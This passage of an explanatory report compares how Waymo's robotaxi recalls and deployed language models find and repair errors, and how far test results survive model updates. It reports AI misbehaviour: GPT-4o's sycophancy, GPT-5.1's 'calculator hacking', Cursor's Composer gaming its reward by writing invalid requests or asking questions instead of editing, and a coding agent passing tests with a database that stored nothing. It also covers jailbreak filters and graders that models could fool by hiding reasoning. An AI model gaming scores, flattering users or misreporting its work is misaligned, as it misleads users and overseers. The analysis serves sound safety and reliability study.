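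One of California's examples shows how much lane closures can vary. In *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, Hogan describes a rolling roadblock, in which a police car with its lights on weaves slowly across all the lanes to hold traffic back. There are no cones or signs, and the closure moves down the road. A Waymo car tried to drive around the roadblock. When Hogan first met one, he didn't know what it was, but he slowed down and stayed behind the police car. An update based on ramp signs in Phoenix and cones near San Francisco would not necessarily make a Waymo car do the same.

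Whether the autumn incidents show a failed repair or a new error depends on how one defines the error. If the error is entering the kinds of construction zone seen in April and May, Waymo repaired it in 79 days, and the autumn incidents may have come from other errors. If it is driving into closed freeway lanes, Waymo was still working on a remedy after 223 days, when it announced the second recall on 20 November. The broader definition is more useful for safety, because road workers need the cars to stay out of a closed lane however it was closed. A developer who uses the narrower definition can report many completed repairs while incidents continue.

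As with the school buses, the raw counts do not show whether the June update helped. Waymo listed 13 incidents before the update and 11 after it, but the fleet had grown, and the number of freeway closures its cars encountered may have changed a lot.

### An officer's hand signals

On 8 May 2026, a Waymo car stopped at an intersection where police officers were directing traffic by hand. Crossing vehicles then blocked its view of the officer. After they passed, the car moved forward without a signal to go and collided with another vehicle. Waymo found that its software did not reliably keep following an officer's instruction once the officer was out of sight.

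Waymo's *NHTSA SGO crash report* (2026) almost certainly describes the same collision, although the copy has the day removed. The crash happened in Austin at 10:01 a.m., at 8 mph, and both cars needed towing. Nobody reported an injury. Waymo sent the report to NHTSA in May, so the company and the regulator knew of the crash about six months before the recall.

Waymo began sending out updates in mid-September. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* gives 6 November as the completion date, 182 days after the crash. Installation alone took about seven weeks, compared with 12 days for the school bus fix. Waymo filed the recall on 19 November, partly because it had been discussing with NHTSA how robotaxis should respond to officers. The accounts of the filing mention no restriction during those six months. A restriction would have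 been hard to design, since an officer may start directing traffic at any intersection after a crash or a power cut.

Waymo linked only one collision to this error, so it will take a long time to learn from real driving whether the update worked. If the fleet would otherwise have had one such collision a year, it would have to go three years without one before a developer could be 95% confident that the rate had fallen. Engineers can test the update sooner in simulation by replaying the intersection with the officer hidden for two seconds or 20, behind a bus or a van, and checking whether the car waits.

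### How long the repairs took

| Error | Cars recalled | First listed incident | First restriction | Fix in every car | Repair lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| School buses | 3,067 | 22 September 2025 | None listed | 17 November 2025 | 56 days |
| Flooded roads | 3,791 | 20 April 2026 | Same day | Not by 6 May 2026 | At least 16 days |
| Closed freeway lanes, June recall | 3,871 | 11 April 2026 | After 9 days | 29 June 2026 | 79 days |
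| Closed freeway lanes, November recall | 4,488 | 1 October 2026 | After 36 days | Not by 20 November 2026 | At least 50 days |
| Hand signals | 4,488 | 8 May 2026 | None reported | 6 November 2026 | 182 days |

The lags run from the first incident that Waymo listed, so they are too short if earlier incidents went unnoticed. The lags for the school buses and the June freeway recall are also accurate only if the fix worked, which the later incidents put in doubt.

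Drexler's 1/N limit requires prompt repair, and the completed repairs here took between eight and 26 weeks. In the school bus case, all 12 citations came after the first known event. Most of the repair time was spent finding the cause, writing the change and testing it, and a faster download would not shorten those steps. Less testing would, but the school bus error may have reached the fleet because a release was insufficiently tested.

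When Waymo used restrictions, they came much sooner, but the narrow ones did not fully prevent the problems. Cars entered closed lanes three days after the company had adjusted its freeway operation, and flooding remained a concern a month after it had changed the maps. Keeping every car off every freeway does prevent freeway incidents, but it also removes the freeway driving that would show whether a new version has improved.

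### Crash rates and recalls

Waymo argues in its defence that its cars crash far less often than human drivers. NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (December 2025) reported the company's figures, which show 91% fewer crashes with serious injuries and 92% fewer crashes with injured pedestrians in the cities where it operates. These are Waymo's own comparisons, but NPR notes that independent analyses by the news site Ars Technica and the newsletter Understanding AI supported the claim that its cars are safer.

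Waymo's cars had driven more than 100 million miles by July 2025. By Kalra and Paddock's calculation, that is more than enough to compare their injury rate with that of human drivers, but too little to compare death rates.

A fleet can have a low crash rate and still have serious defects. Kalra and Paddock put the rate for human drivers at 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, so a fleet with 90% fewer would cause about eight over the same distance. If a defect in handling closed lanes added one injury to that total, the fleet would still cause almost 89% fewer injuries than human drivers, but people working in the closed lanes would bear most of the extra risk.

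Crash rates also leave out incidents that end without a crash, as almost all of those in the four cases did. For example, they exclude the 24 listed trips into closed freeway lanes but include the January 2026 collision in Santa Monica, in which a Waymo car braked from 17 mph and struck a child who had run out between waiting cars, causing minor injuries. A driver who repeatedly entered construction zones at speed would therefore have a clean crash record until they hit someone.

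A Waymo spokesperson told Engadget that the November recalls were "standard steps" in validating and refining the technology as the company expands into more complex driving environments. Hogan similarly expects robotaxi companies to learn to handle the many unwritten customs of the road "recall by recall" as they encounter them.

This is a fair description of the hand-signal case, where a low-speed collision revealed a specific mistake and Waymo corrected it, though slowly. A company that reports its mistakes will have more recalls than one that hides them, so the number of recalls alone is not evidence of a bad system. The description fits the freeway case less well. Waymo found the problem, updated every car and put the fleet back on freeways, but about three months later its cars were again driving into closed lanes. Refining the system this way is tolerable only while the incidents remain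 harmless, and whether a car that enters a closed freeway lane at night hurts anyone depends partly on where the road crew is working.

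## How are errors found and repaired in deployed language models?

Errors are harder to find in language models than in driverless cars. Anyone nearby can see a car enter a closed freeway lane, but often only one person sees a language model's bad answer, and that person may not realise that anything is wrong. Repairs are usually easier to install in language models, because the developer runs the model on servers and users have nothing to download. In the cases that OpenAI and Anthropic have described publicly, repairs took between four days and about six weeks, and installing them was rarely the longest part.

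### What users report

Users can report a bad answer by pressing a thumbs-down button or sending a comment. Some complain even when nothing has changed, so the developer has to notice an increase in complaints. Suppose users normally mark 1% of answers as bad, but mark 20% of the answers spoiled by a new fault (both figures are invented). If the fault affects 0.8% of requests, the share of answers marked bad rises from 1% to about 1.15%, which is easy to mistake for ordinary weekly variation. If it affects 16%, the share rises to about 4%, which is hard to miss. A fault at Anthropic in August 2025 at first affected 0.8% of requests to one model, and 16% in its worst hour, 26 days later. Anthropic found the early complaints hard to distinguish from the usual ones.

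Users also have little reason to report an error they like. Someone who makes a rash decision because a model flattered them may give the conversation a thumbs-up, and is unlikely to change the rating later when the decision goes wrong.

### Automated review of conversations

A developer can also have another language model read the conversations. Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four GPT-5-series models for their study of release forecasts. This kind of review can find faults that users can't see, such as calculator hacking, where the user gets a believable answer and has no reason to doubt that the model searched for it. The behaviour first appeared with GPT-5.1, and the researchers concluded afterwards that their audit would have caught it before release.

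Each grader checked the last reply of a conversation for one kind of misbehaviour, so it could miss harm that builds up over many replies. The graders often relied on the model's written reasoning to detect deception, and Williams and colleagues warn that future models may reason less legibly or learn to hide their intentions. A rising rate of misbehaviour also doesn't identify its cause. Rates often varied more during one model's deployment than between models, partly because OpenAI was also changing system prompts and other settings.

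Graders need a definition of the misbehaviour, so Anthropic built a tool called Clio for problems that nobody has defined. *Clio* (2024), by Alex Tamkin and colleagues, describes how the tool analysed a million conversations with Claude, the company's language model. The tool groups similar conversations and summarises each group, so a person can look through the groups for anything unexpected. Platformer's *How Claude uses AI to identify new threats* gives the example of writing keywords for a blog, which is harmless in one conversation but abusive when somebody does it across many accounts. Clio suits problems that form a pattern, since a fault that spoils a handful of unrelated conversations will probably not form its own group.

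Privacy rules limit what developers can learn about errors from users' conversations. OpenAI's sample of 1.3 million conversations came only from users who let the company use their data to improve its models. It excluded programmers who connect to the model directly and "temporary chats", which people may well choose for sensitive subjects. Clio extracts only general patterns and omits private details, according to Anthropic's *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?* Such rules protect users, but developers may therefore know least about the conversations where a mistake would do the most harm.

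### Filters and outsiders

Many developers run a classifier alongside the main model. This smaller model reads each message and decides whether to block it. Each blocked message also alerts the developer to possible misuse. However, the classifier does not block kinds of harm that it fails to recognise, so a low number of blocked messages can mean that it is working badly.

Outside researchers sometimes find errors that a company has missed. In spring 2026, while programmers were complaining about Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, Stella Laurenzo analysed 6,852 of its session files, containing 234,760 tool calls. According to InfoQ (2026), she found that Claude had started editing code sooner and studying it less beforehand. Anthropic's own account did not confirm every claim, but the causes it found closely matched the symptoms. Outsiders can measure such a change in some users' records,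 but finding the cause usually takes the developer, who knows what it altered and when.

### What each repair changes

The quickest repair is usually a change to the system prompt, the instructions that the developer places ahead of every conversation. A new instruction can reach all users of a product within hours. However, it does not change the model's weights, so the tendency behind the error remains, and the model may not follow the instruction every time. The change also does not reach customers who use the model outside that product and write their own instructions.

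A rollback replaces the current version with the previous one. This removes any error the latest update introduced, but it leaves older errors in place and also removes the update's improvements.

Filters block bad requests or answers without changing the model. *A Framework for Rapidly Developing and Deploying Protection* (Swanda, Chang and colleagues, 2025) describes a two-stage approach used at Cisco. When analysts learn of a new attack, they first write a rule that matches its characteristic text, test the rule against ordinary prompts and deploy it. The rule blocks little except close copies of that attack. The company then generates more examples and trains a classifier on them, which takes longer but covers more variations. Retraining can make the classifier block messages that it used to allow, so Cisco first runs each new version on live traffic without letting it block anything,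 then introduces it gradually.

Further training changes the model's weights, so it can reduce a family of related errors but may also cause regressions, and developers therefore try to keep the change narrow. For Composer 2.5, a coding model, Cursor used a method that adjusts the weights for a single turn of a conversation, and applied it to matters such as coding style.

Releasing a new model is the slowest way to repair errors. According to Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain's *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, most providers release one only every few months. A new model may remove errors that years of patching would not, but it can also introduce new ones, such as GPT-5.1's calculator hacking.

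A prompt or a filter can limit the damage while engineers prepare a change to the weights. But if the temporary repair seems good enough, they may never make the permanent one.

### GPT-4o in April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT. The update made the model sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company came to release the update.

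The automated tests, including those of the model's behaviour, generally looked good. OpenAI had also run an A/B test, which compares two versions on similar groups of people, and the small number of users who got the update seemed to like it. Some of the experts who try each model by hand said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, but its release process had no test for it. It therefore had only a few experts' impressions to weigh against good results from the automated tests and the A/B test, and it decided to release the update.

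The A/B test was poorly suited to catching this error. Among other changes, the update added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which OpenAI believes weakened the main signal that had been limiting sycophancy. The company also used such ratings to judge the A/B test. If people tend to rate agreeable answers highly, the training will produce more of them and the result will look like an improvement in the test.

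OpenAI monitored early reactions over the weekend, and by Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. Late that night, the company changed the system prompt to reduce the sycophancy. It began a rollback on Monday, which took about 24 hours because engineers wanted to avoid causing new problems. The repair lag was about five days from the start of the release. This was shorter than for any of Waymo's completed repairs, but OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* puts ChatGPT's audience at 500 million people a week, so many of them could have used the sycophantic version.

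Sycophancy in this update was common enough for people to notice within days. A modest sample of ordinary conversations would probably have contained plenty of examples, so this was a routine error, which OpenAI missed because it was not measuring sycophancy. Willison quoted the company's admission that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" in a post also called *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*.

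OpenAI added tests for sycophancy to its release process. It also said that problems with a model's personality, reliability or honesty could now block a release, even if the only evidence was testers' judgement and the A/B results looked good. It planned to offer some versions to volunteers first, and to announce even small updates. The rollback removed the increase in sycophancy, but the earlier version of GPT-4o could still be sycophantic. OpenAI said it would keep refining its training and system prompts to make the model less so.

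### Six changes at Anthropic

Anthropic has twice investigated complaints that Claude's answers had become worse, and each time it found three causes. All six were changes to the software around the model:

| Change | Introduced | Repaired | Repair lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some requests went to the wrong servers | 5 August 2025 | 18 September 2025 | 44 days |
| Stray characters and errors appeared in answers | 25 August 2025 | 2 September 2025 | 8 days |
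| The most probable next word sometimes disappeared | 25 or 26 August 2025 | 12 September 2025 | 17 or 18 days |
| Claude Code reasoned less by default | 4 March 2026 | 7 April 2026 | 34 days |
| Claude Code repeatedly lost its earlier reasoning | 26 March 2026 | 10 April 2026 | 15 days |
| An instruction limited the length of answers | 16 April 2026 | 20 April 2026 | 4 days |

A test result for a frozen model therefore covers less than it seems to, because users' experience also depends on the servers, settings and instructions around the model, which can change while the weights stay the same.

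Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes the first three. The routing fault sent some short requests to servers set up for very long ones. It affected few people until 29 August, when a routine change in how the company shared work between servers made it much more common. About 30% of the Claude Code users active in that period had at least one message sent to the wrong server. Later messages in a conversation tended to go to the same server as the first, so some users got bad answers repeatedly while others got none. Anthropic runs Claude on three kinds of hardware and the three faults overlapped, so the complaints seemed contradictory. The company deployed the routing fix on 4 September, but it took another two weeks to reach every platform.

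Claude's software chooses each token from among the most probable ones. In December 2024, Anthropic's engineers found that it occasionally dropped the most probable token, and they added a workaround. They removed the workaround in August 2025 because they believed they had fixed the underlying cause. Removing it exposed a second fault, in the fast approximate method used to find the most probable tokens, which sometimes returned completely wrong results. The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next. Anthropic eventually replaced the method with an exact calculation, which is slightly less efficient.

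Anthropic's tests missed these faults partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so a test that scores only the final answer may not detect it. The test scores also varied a good deal even when nothing was wrong. Privacy rules then slowed the diagnosis by limiting engineers' access to conversations that users had not reported, which they needed to reproduce the faults. Anthropic promised more sensitive tests, tests that run continuously on its live systems, and better tools for investigating complaints.

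Half a year later, Anthropic was again learning of its mistakes from users. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* covers the three changes of spring 2026. In one of them, Anthropic deliberately reduced Claude Code's reasoning, because it sometimes thought for so long that it seemed to have frozen, and a lower setting was much faster and only slightly less capable in the company's tests. Users disagreed about whether this was worth it, and Anthropic changed the setting back after a month of complaints. Tests could measure speed and quality, but not which of the two customers preferred.

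The loss of earlier reasoning was an ordinary bug. If a user left a session idle for over an hour, the software was supposed to delete old reasoning once, to save money when the session resumed. Instead, it deleted reasoning at every later turn, so Claude kept working with less and less record of why it had chosen its actions. The change had passed human and automated code reviews, several kinds of automated test, and use by Anthropic's staff. Few of these checks are likely to have included an hour of idle time. Two unrelated experiments also made the bug hard to reproduce, and finding and confirming the cause took more than a week. Anthropic later had two of its models review the faulty code along with all the surrounding code, and Claude Opus 4.7 found the bug while Opus 4.6 did not.

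The instruction to keep answers short was added because the new model was verbose. Several weeks of internal testing showed no drop in scores. During the investigation, engineers removed instructions one at a time and ran a wider set of tests, one of which showed a 3% drop with this instruction in place. They withdrew it immediately. Changes to a system prompt can evidently cause regressions as quickly as they repair them. Anthropic now says it will run a broad set of tests on every system prompt change to Claude Code, release riskier changes gradually and have more of its staff use the public version.

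### Repairing a filter after one example

A repair is more useful if it also covers cases that nobody has reported. Researchers have studied this mainly for jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model do what its developer trained it to refuse. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) argued that developers should learn to block new jailbreaks quickly, since nobody had built a model that resists all of them.

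Researchers gave a defence one successful example from each of six families of attack. They used another language model to write up to 1,000 similar prompts per family, then retrained the classifier that screened incoming messages on these prompts. They tested it on fresh attacks from the same families and on altered versions that were not in its training data. Retraining cut the success rate of the fresh attacks by a factor of more than 240 and that of the altered ones by more than 15. A defence based on matching text also worked well on fresh attacks, but its effectiveness fell much more than the classifier's on altered ones.

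Across both sets of attacks, the average success rate was 12% when the researchers retrained the classifier on the original examples alone, and about 1.3% when they added the generated prompts. The classifier refused only slightly more harmless messages than before, but the researchers had trained and tested it on messages from the same collection, which probably made the increase look smaller than it would be on other messages.

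If each attempt has a 1.3% chance of success, someone who makes 100 independent attempts has a 73% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are not independent, and an attacker who learns how the filter works may do better.

Peng and colleagues assumed that the developer can recognise a successful jailbreak after it happens. They wrote that rapid response suits failures that are individually minor, but may be inadequate where one answer can directly cause substantial harm.

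By 2026, the Chinese security company Sangfor was using a similar method on live traffic. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes the system, which updates the company's filter. When the filter lets something harmful through, security staff spend about two hours confirming the problem and collecting at least 30 examples. Language models then write about 4,000 training examples, half of them harmless, in five hours. Checking and selecting these takes three hours and retraining takes six, for a total of 16 hours. Some rounds need another eight hours of training. Staff used to spend 40 to 90 hours on the same job.

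The harmless examples teach the filter to judge what a message asks for as well as its subject. Those about gambling included requests for material that discourages it. Before the update, the filter caught 43% of the messages that promoted or assisted gambling and wrongly blocked 18% of the harmless ones. Afterwards, it caught 99% and wrongly blocked 1.5%.

The system checks each new version for regressions before installing it. Ming and colleagues used a score out of 100 that falls when the filter misses harmful messages or blocks harmless ones. A new version must score at least 95 on the new problem and lose no more than five points on any earlier one. Each version starts from the same base model and trains on the examples kept from every previous round. After six rounds, the filter scored slightly higher than at the start on five of six general tests and about a quarter of a point lower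 on the other.

Between April and June 2026, the system dealt with 14 of 15 new problems and left the other to staff after failing twice. Sangfor, the vendor, reported these figures itself and drew its main test sets largely from its own customers' traffic. The filter handles only single messages and single exchanges. The 16 hours start when somebody has noticed the problem, so the full delay before repair is longer.

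Errors are harder to notice when the message looks ordinary. Ming and colleagues compared their system with an earlier one, AdaptiveGuard, which retrains itself when it detects odd-looking prompts. AdaptiveGuard did well on most disguised attacks but scored only 19 on one kind of political misinformation, because the messages read like ordinary text and never triggered retraining. Sangfor mostly hears of such gaps from customers. It also looks for messages whose meaning is far from anything in the training data, and sends them to its staff once it has found 30 similar ones. If a new harm appears once in a million messages, finding 30 examples takes about 30 million messages.

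### Retraining every few hours

Cursor, which makes a code editor, has gone further and trains its models on what users do with their output. Its Tab model suggests the next change to a program as the user types, and receives over 400 million requests a day. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain explain the training with a simplified scoring rule, in which an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one loses 0.25 and showing nothing scores zero. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected score for showing a suggestion is

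0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

so the model does best by making a suggestion only when p is above 25%. Cursor needed 1.5 to 2 hours to release each new version and collect the data for the next. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them 28% more often.

Jackson, Trapani and colleagues write in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that Cursor can release an improved version of Composer, its coding agent, as often as every five hours. In that time, the company collects billions of tokens from users' sessions, turns users' reactions into scores, adjusts the model's weights and tests the new version for significant regressions. If the results are good, it releases that version. In A/B tests of Composer 1.5, this training made the agent's edits 2.28% more likely to stay in the user's code and reduced dissatisfied replies from users by 3.13%.

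The training also produced two new errors. To read a file or run a command, Composer has to write a request in a fixed format. Cursor had been discarding any example with an invalid request, so Composer was not penalised for failing those tasks, and it learned to write invalid requests on tasks where it was likely to fail. Cursor corrected this by counting such cases as failures. The second error, which was harder to see, arose because part of the score depended on the edits Composer made, so it could avoid a bad score by asking the user a question instead. Questions are often useful, but the share of replies with edits fell steeply until Cursor noticed the trend in its monitoring and changed the scoring.

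Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is harder to get away with among real users than in a simulation, because people who want their work done will object, so each attempt serves as a bug report. This is plausible for a coding agent that avoids writing code. It works less well when users like the error, as they did with GPT-4o, or don't notice it. Under the simplified rule for Tab, an accepted suggestion with a hidden bug earns the same reward of 0.75 as a correct one. Checking whether an edit stays in the user's code is a better measure, since people delete code that turns out to be wrong. But Composer usually gets its feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit, and a bug may take months to cause trouble.

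## Do test results still hold after the model changes?

Cursor can release a new version of Composer every five hours, and each version replaces the weights that passed the previous round of tests. The new version will probably still do most of what the old one did, but the old results can't show where it has become worse.

### Why a small change can spread

Each output of a neural network depends on many weights, and each weight affects many outputs. Training that corrects one answer therefore slightly shifts others, so a fix for school buses can change how the network handles speed bumps.

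Most of these shifts are too small to matter, but even a small one can change what the model does when two scores are close. Suppose a driving model takes whichever action has the higher score, and at some junction it gives "wait" 2.1 and "go" 2.0. If an update meant for school buses also lowers the score for "wait" by 0.2, the car will now drive on at that junction, even though the update wasn't meant to change its behaviour there.

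*Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025), a study of image classifiers, explains that when the margins between categories shrink, a slight shift can overturn even a confident correct answer. The risk is highest when the developer adds categories. For example, a classifier that is taught to recognise tow trucks may start to label some ordinary lorries as tow trucks.

A model with a new design can differ much more from its predecessor. *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (2024) points out that it may make fewer errors but make them on different inputs. It can also lose some of its predecessor's resistance to inputs altered by an attacker, a loss that an ordinary accuracy test would not measure.

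### Negative flips

A negative flip is a case that the old version got right and the new version gets wrong. A positive flip is the reverse. Suppose a developer gives both versions the same 10,000 questions:

| | New version right | New version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Old version right** | 7,500 | 500 |
| **Old version wrong** | 900 | 1,100 |

The score rose from 80% to 84%, but the update introduced 500 new errors. The two scores alone are consistent with anywhere from zero to 1,600 new errors. An average also weights all questions equally, so the update counts as an improvement even if the 900 corrected answers are about film trivia and some of the 500 new errors are about drug doses.

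Researchers measure flips in different ways, so their percentages are not always comparable. *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020) divides the negative flips by all the cases, which gives 5% here. Dividing by the cases that the old version got right gives 6.25%. *Measuring and Reducing Model Update Regression in Structured Prediction for NLP* (2022) also divides the negative flips by the new version's errors. In this example, 31% of those errors would not have occurred if the developer had kept the old version.

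Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, measured negative flips in real releases. They compared five pairs of successive models from the Qwen, Llama, Mistral and Gemma families, each with seven to nine billion parameters. Every update raised average accuracy, by 4 to 20 percentage points. On one set of programming problems, the old versions had solved 43 to 125 problems, and each new version failed 10 to 17 of those its predecessor had solved, which is at least 8% for every update. On a larger set, the old versions had solved 121 to 296 problems, and the new versions failed 17 to 40 of them, or at least 5.7% for every update.

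Some of the new errors were on easy questions. One was about the weekly earnings of a teacher who gives five classes each weekday and eight on Saturday, with 15 students in each class paying $15 each. Qwen2.5 correctly answered $7,425. Its successor, Qwen3, answered $2,925, which is the total for one weekday plus Saturday.

*MUSCLE* (2024) reports negative flip rates of more than 60% for some updates and tasks. The scoring method can explain part of such figures, because the researchers scored summaries on a continuous scale, where even a slight drop may count as a flip. They also found more flips when an update brought a smaller overall gain, so a developer can't assume that a minor improvement has changed little.

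Sheng and Lu had each model always choose the most probable next token, so that its answers were repeatable. In normal use, some apparent flips are due to chance. A model that answers a question correctly 90% of the time will be right on the first attempt and wrong on the second in 9% of pairs of attempts, even without an update. To find out what an update changed, a developer therefore has to sample several answers from each version.

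### Finding the broken cases

Retesting only the cases where the old version had been unsure could save a developer effort, but it would miss many regressions in code. Sheng and Lu randomly paired an answer that later flipped with one that stayed correct, and checked which of the two the old version had been less sure of. Guessing would pick the flipped answer in 50% of pairs. The old version had been less sure of the flipped answer in 74% to 84% of pairs for multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, and in 44% to 64% for the smaller set of programming problems.

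Another option is to keep the old version running and send it the requests that the new version will probably get wrong. In Sheng and Lu's trial, the old version received 10% of requests. This repaired some negative flips but also lost correct answers that only the new version would have given. In one of the three examples they describe in detail, the method caught 29% of the flips and raised accuracy by 1.8 points, but the other two showed no clear gain. They also chose the warning signals for selecting requests after seeing the results, which a developer could not do with a new release.

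Developers can also try to prevent negative flips during training. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) lists several methods, including training the new model to imitate the old one, combining several models, and limiting the number of negative flips. Such a limit applies directly only to the examples that the developer checks, so it can miss a rare error that the new model introduces.

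### Between full credit and none

A developer could treat the new version as if it had passed the old version's tests, but the negative flips show why this is unsafe. At the other extreme, the developer could give the old results no credit and start testing again. Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021), in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety*, describe the industrial standard IEC 61508 as close to this second extreme, because it accepts a record of past use only for an identical system under identical conditions.

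They consider it too strict to discard old test results whenever the model changes. A small change can radically reduce reliability, but it rarely does, so the old results are still relevant, though less than before. Starting from zero would also require far more testing. A company that releases a version every five hours would have to run three million error-free trials almost five times a day to rule out a one-in-a-million error in each version.

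Some regulators instead ask for a comparison with an existing system. *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced* (Littlewood, Salako and colleagues, 2020) gives two examples. American rules let the maker of a new medical device use a simpler approval process if it shows that the device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market. French railway law requires a changed system to be at least as safe as before. Neither standard specifies how much confidence in the old system an engineer should transfer to the new one.

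A simple calculation shows what is at stake. Suppose a developer is 95% sure that the failure rate is below some limit, and thinks that each update has a 5% chance of pushing it above that limit. After one update, belief in the limit falls to 0.95 × 0.95, or about 90%. After ten, it is 57%. If b is the chance that an update breaks the limit, belief after k updates is

0.95 × (1 − b)^k

| Updates | b = 5% | b = 1% | b = 0.1% |
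|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 94% | 95% |
| 10 | 57% | 86% | 94% |
| 100 | 0.6% | 35% | 86% |

At one release every five hours, ten updates take about two days and a hundred take three weeks. The calculation assumes that the developer runs no new tests, that the updates are independent and that a later update never repairs what an earlier one broke. Under these assumptions, old test results quickly lose their value as evidence, even if the update process is fairly safe.

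A developer could estimate b from its own record. To be 95% confident that b is below 5%, it would need about 60 updates in a row that left the limit intact, and it would have to test each one well enough to confirm this.

### New tests for a changed system

New tests can restore some of the belief lost after an update, and they can be shorter than the original ones. Suppose the limit is one failure in 1,000 tasks, and belief that the model meets it has fallen to 90% after an update. If a broken version would fail once in 100 tasks, 300 trials without a failure raise that belief to about 99%, even if the intact version is only just within the limit. Without the earlier results, the developer would need about 3,000 such trials for 95% confidence. But if a broken version would fail once in 500 tasks, 300 trials without a failure raise the belief only to about 93%, because the broken version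 would pass them all more than half the time.

The developer therefore needs to know how bad a broken version would be, but usually doesn't. Strigini (2025) illustrates how much this matters with an example in workshop slides. An engineer is 90% sure that a system fails once in 10 million missions but thinks there is a 10% chance that it fails once in 100. The overall probability of failure is then about one in 1,000 per mission. Nearly all of that comes from the 10% doubt, so improving the one-in-10-million estimate would hardly change the result.

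Ordinary Bayesian statistics requires the engineer to assign a probability to every possible failure rate before testing. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) proposed a method, called conservative Bayesian inference, in which the engineer states only what the evidence supports, such as 90% confidence that the failure rate is below one in 10,000. The method then uses whichever set of probabilities consistent with that statement gives the worst result after the tests.

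After n clean trials, the worst case for the remaining 10% is a system with a failure rate of roughly 1/n. The trials would have exposed a system that always fails, and one that almost never fails would do little harm. A rate near 1/n is high enough to matter but low enough to have a fair chance of passing. The most troublesome faults in Bishop and Bloomfield's theory of reliability growth have the same rate for the same reason.

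Littlewood and colleagues extended the method to a system that replaces an older one. In one of their examples, an engineer is 99% sure that the old system fails on no more than one demand in 1,000, and 90% sure that the new one is no worse. Before any tests of the new system, its worst-case expected failure rate is

1 − (0.90 − 0.01) × (1 − 0.001) ≈ 0.11

or 11%, because the method allows for the possibility that the new system always fails if it is worse than the old one. Even a few clean tests rule this out:

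| Clean tests of the new system | 90% sure it is no worse | 99% sure it is no worse |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11% | 2.1% |
| 10 | 0.51% | 0.17% |
| 1,000 | 0.104% | 0.101% |
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 0.1% |

The figure never falls below 0.1%, because the engineer has said only that the old system is probably at least that good, and in the worst case it is no better. After 10,000 tests without an error, the rule of three gives 95% confidence in a rate below 0.03% without using the old evidence. So old evidence used this way helps most when the new version has had few tests of its own.

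### When an improvement is harder to test

Littlewood and colleagues proved that starting with the old version's probabilities and updating them with new tests is optimistic rather than cautious, even if an engineer is certain that the new version is no worse.

Suppose the old version, if bad, failed one task in ten, and the update would reduce that rate to one in 1,000. The new version is no worse than the old one, but any remaining faults are harder to detect. Passing 500 tests without a failure would practically rule out a failure rate of one in ten, but a version that fails once in 1,000 tasks has a 61% chance of passing all 500. An engineer who still assumed the old failure rate for a bad version would conclude too soon that the new version was good.

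In one numerical example, the old system had an average failure rate of about one in 1,000. If the new system passes 10,000 tests without a failure, using the old probabilities gives an expected failure rate of about 8 in 100,000, compared with 14 in 100,000 in the worst case. After 100,000 such tests, the worst-case rate is about three times the optimistic estimate from the old probabilities.

A very good record can also stop helping. Salako and colleagues considered a driverless car that has driven in one city and is about to start in another, where conditions are probably no harder. The developer wants 95% confidence that the car causes no more than one fatal event per 100 million miles, and is already 90% confident that the true rate is a hundred times lower. With no evidence from the first city, the car would need to drive 75.5 million miles in the second without a fatal event.

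At first, more miles in the first city reduce the distance the car must drive in the second, sometimes to zero. But in the examples with 95% confidence that the second city is no harder, the benefit peaks at around 500 million miles. With many more, the required distance rises again, eventually without limit. This is because a better record in the first city makes it more likely that the car is almost perfect there, which makes it easier to do worse elsewhere. The developer has given no limit on how much worse. More miles in the first city can't provide one, but evidence about how badly a change of city can affect the car would.

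The calculation also depends on the reason for believing a system has improved. Salako and colleagues say that confidence in a bug fix should reflect how often similar fixes have made things worse. They have more confidence in an added safety monitor that can only stop dangerous actions, because the new system then fails dangerously only where the old one did. A filter on the answers of an unchanged language model is similar. It may block useful answers, but it doesn't create harmful ones, so more of the old safety evidence still applies than after a change to the weights.

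### Why a replayed incident is not enough

After a repair, developers usually replay the incident that led to it. The new version can pass this test by learning something too narrow to help with similar cases. For example, a car trained on a recording of one overturned lorry may learn to brake for a white roof across two lanes at dusk, but fail to recognise an overturned red lorry at noon.

In *Reality Is the Final Verifier*, Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) describe an extreme case of passing tests without doing the job. They asked a coding agent to speed up a key-value store, a simple database that saves values under names and returns them. The agent's version handled six times as many requests and passed every correctness test, but it did not save the values. The test values followed a predictable pattern, so the program recalculated them whenever they were needed.

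The researchers identify two gaps. The written requirements did not say that the database had to store whatever a customer gave it, which had seemed too obvious to mention. The tests also used predictable values, unlike real customers' data. More tests with the same pattern would not have closed either gap.

Testing on past incidents has a similar weakness. Suppose a developer has collected 500 incidents and the new version passes them all. The developer can't use the rule of three to conclude that the failure rate is below 3 in 500, because the incidents are not a random sample of future use and the developer has adjusted the model until it passed them.

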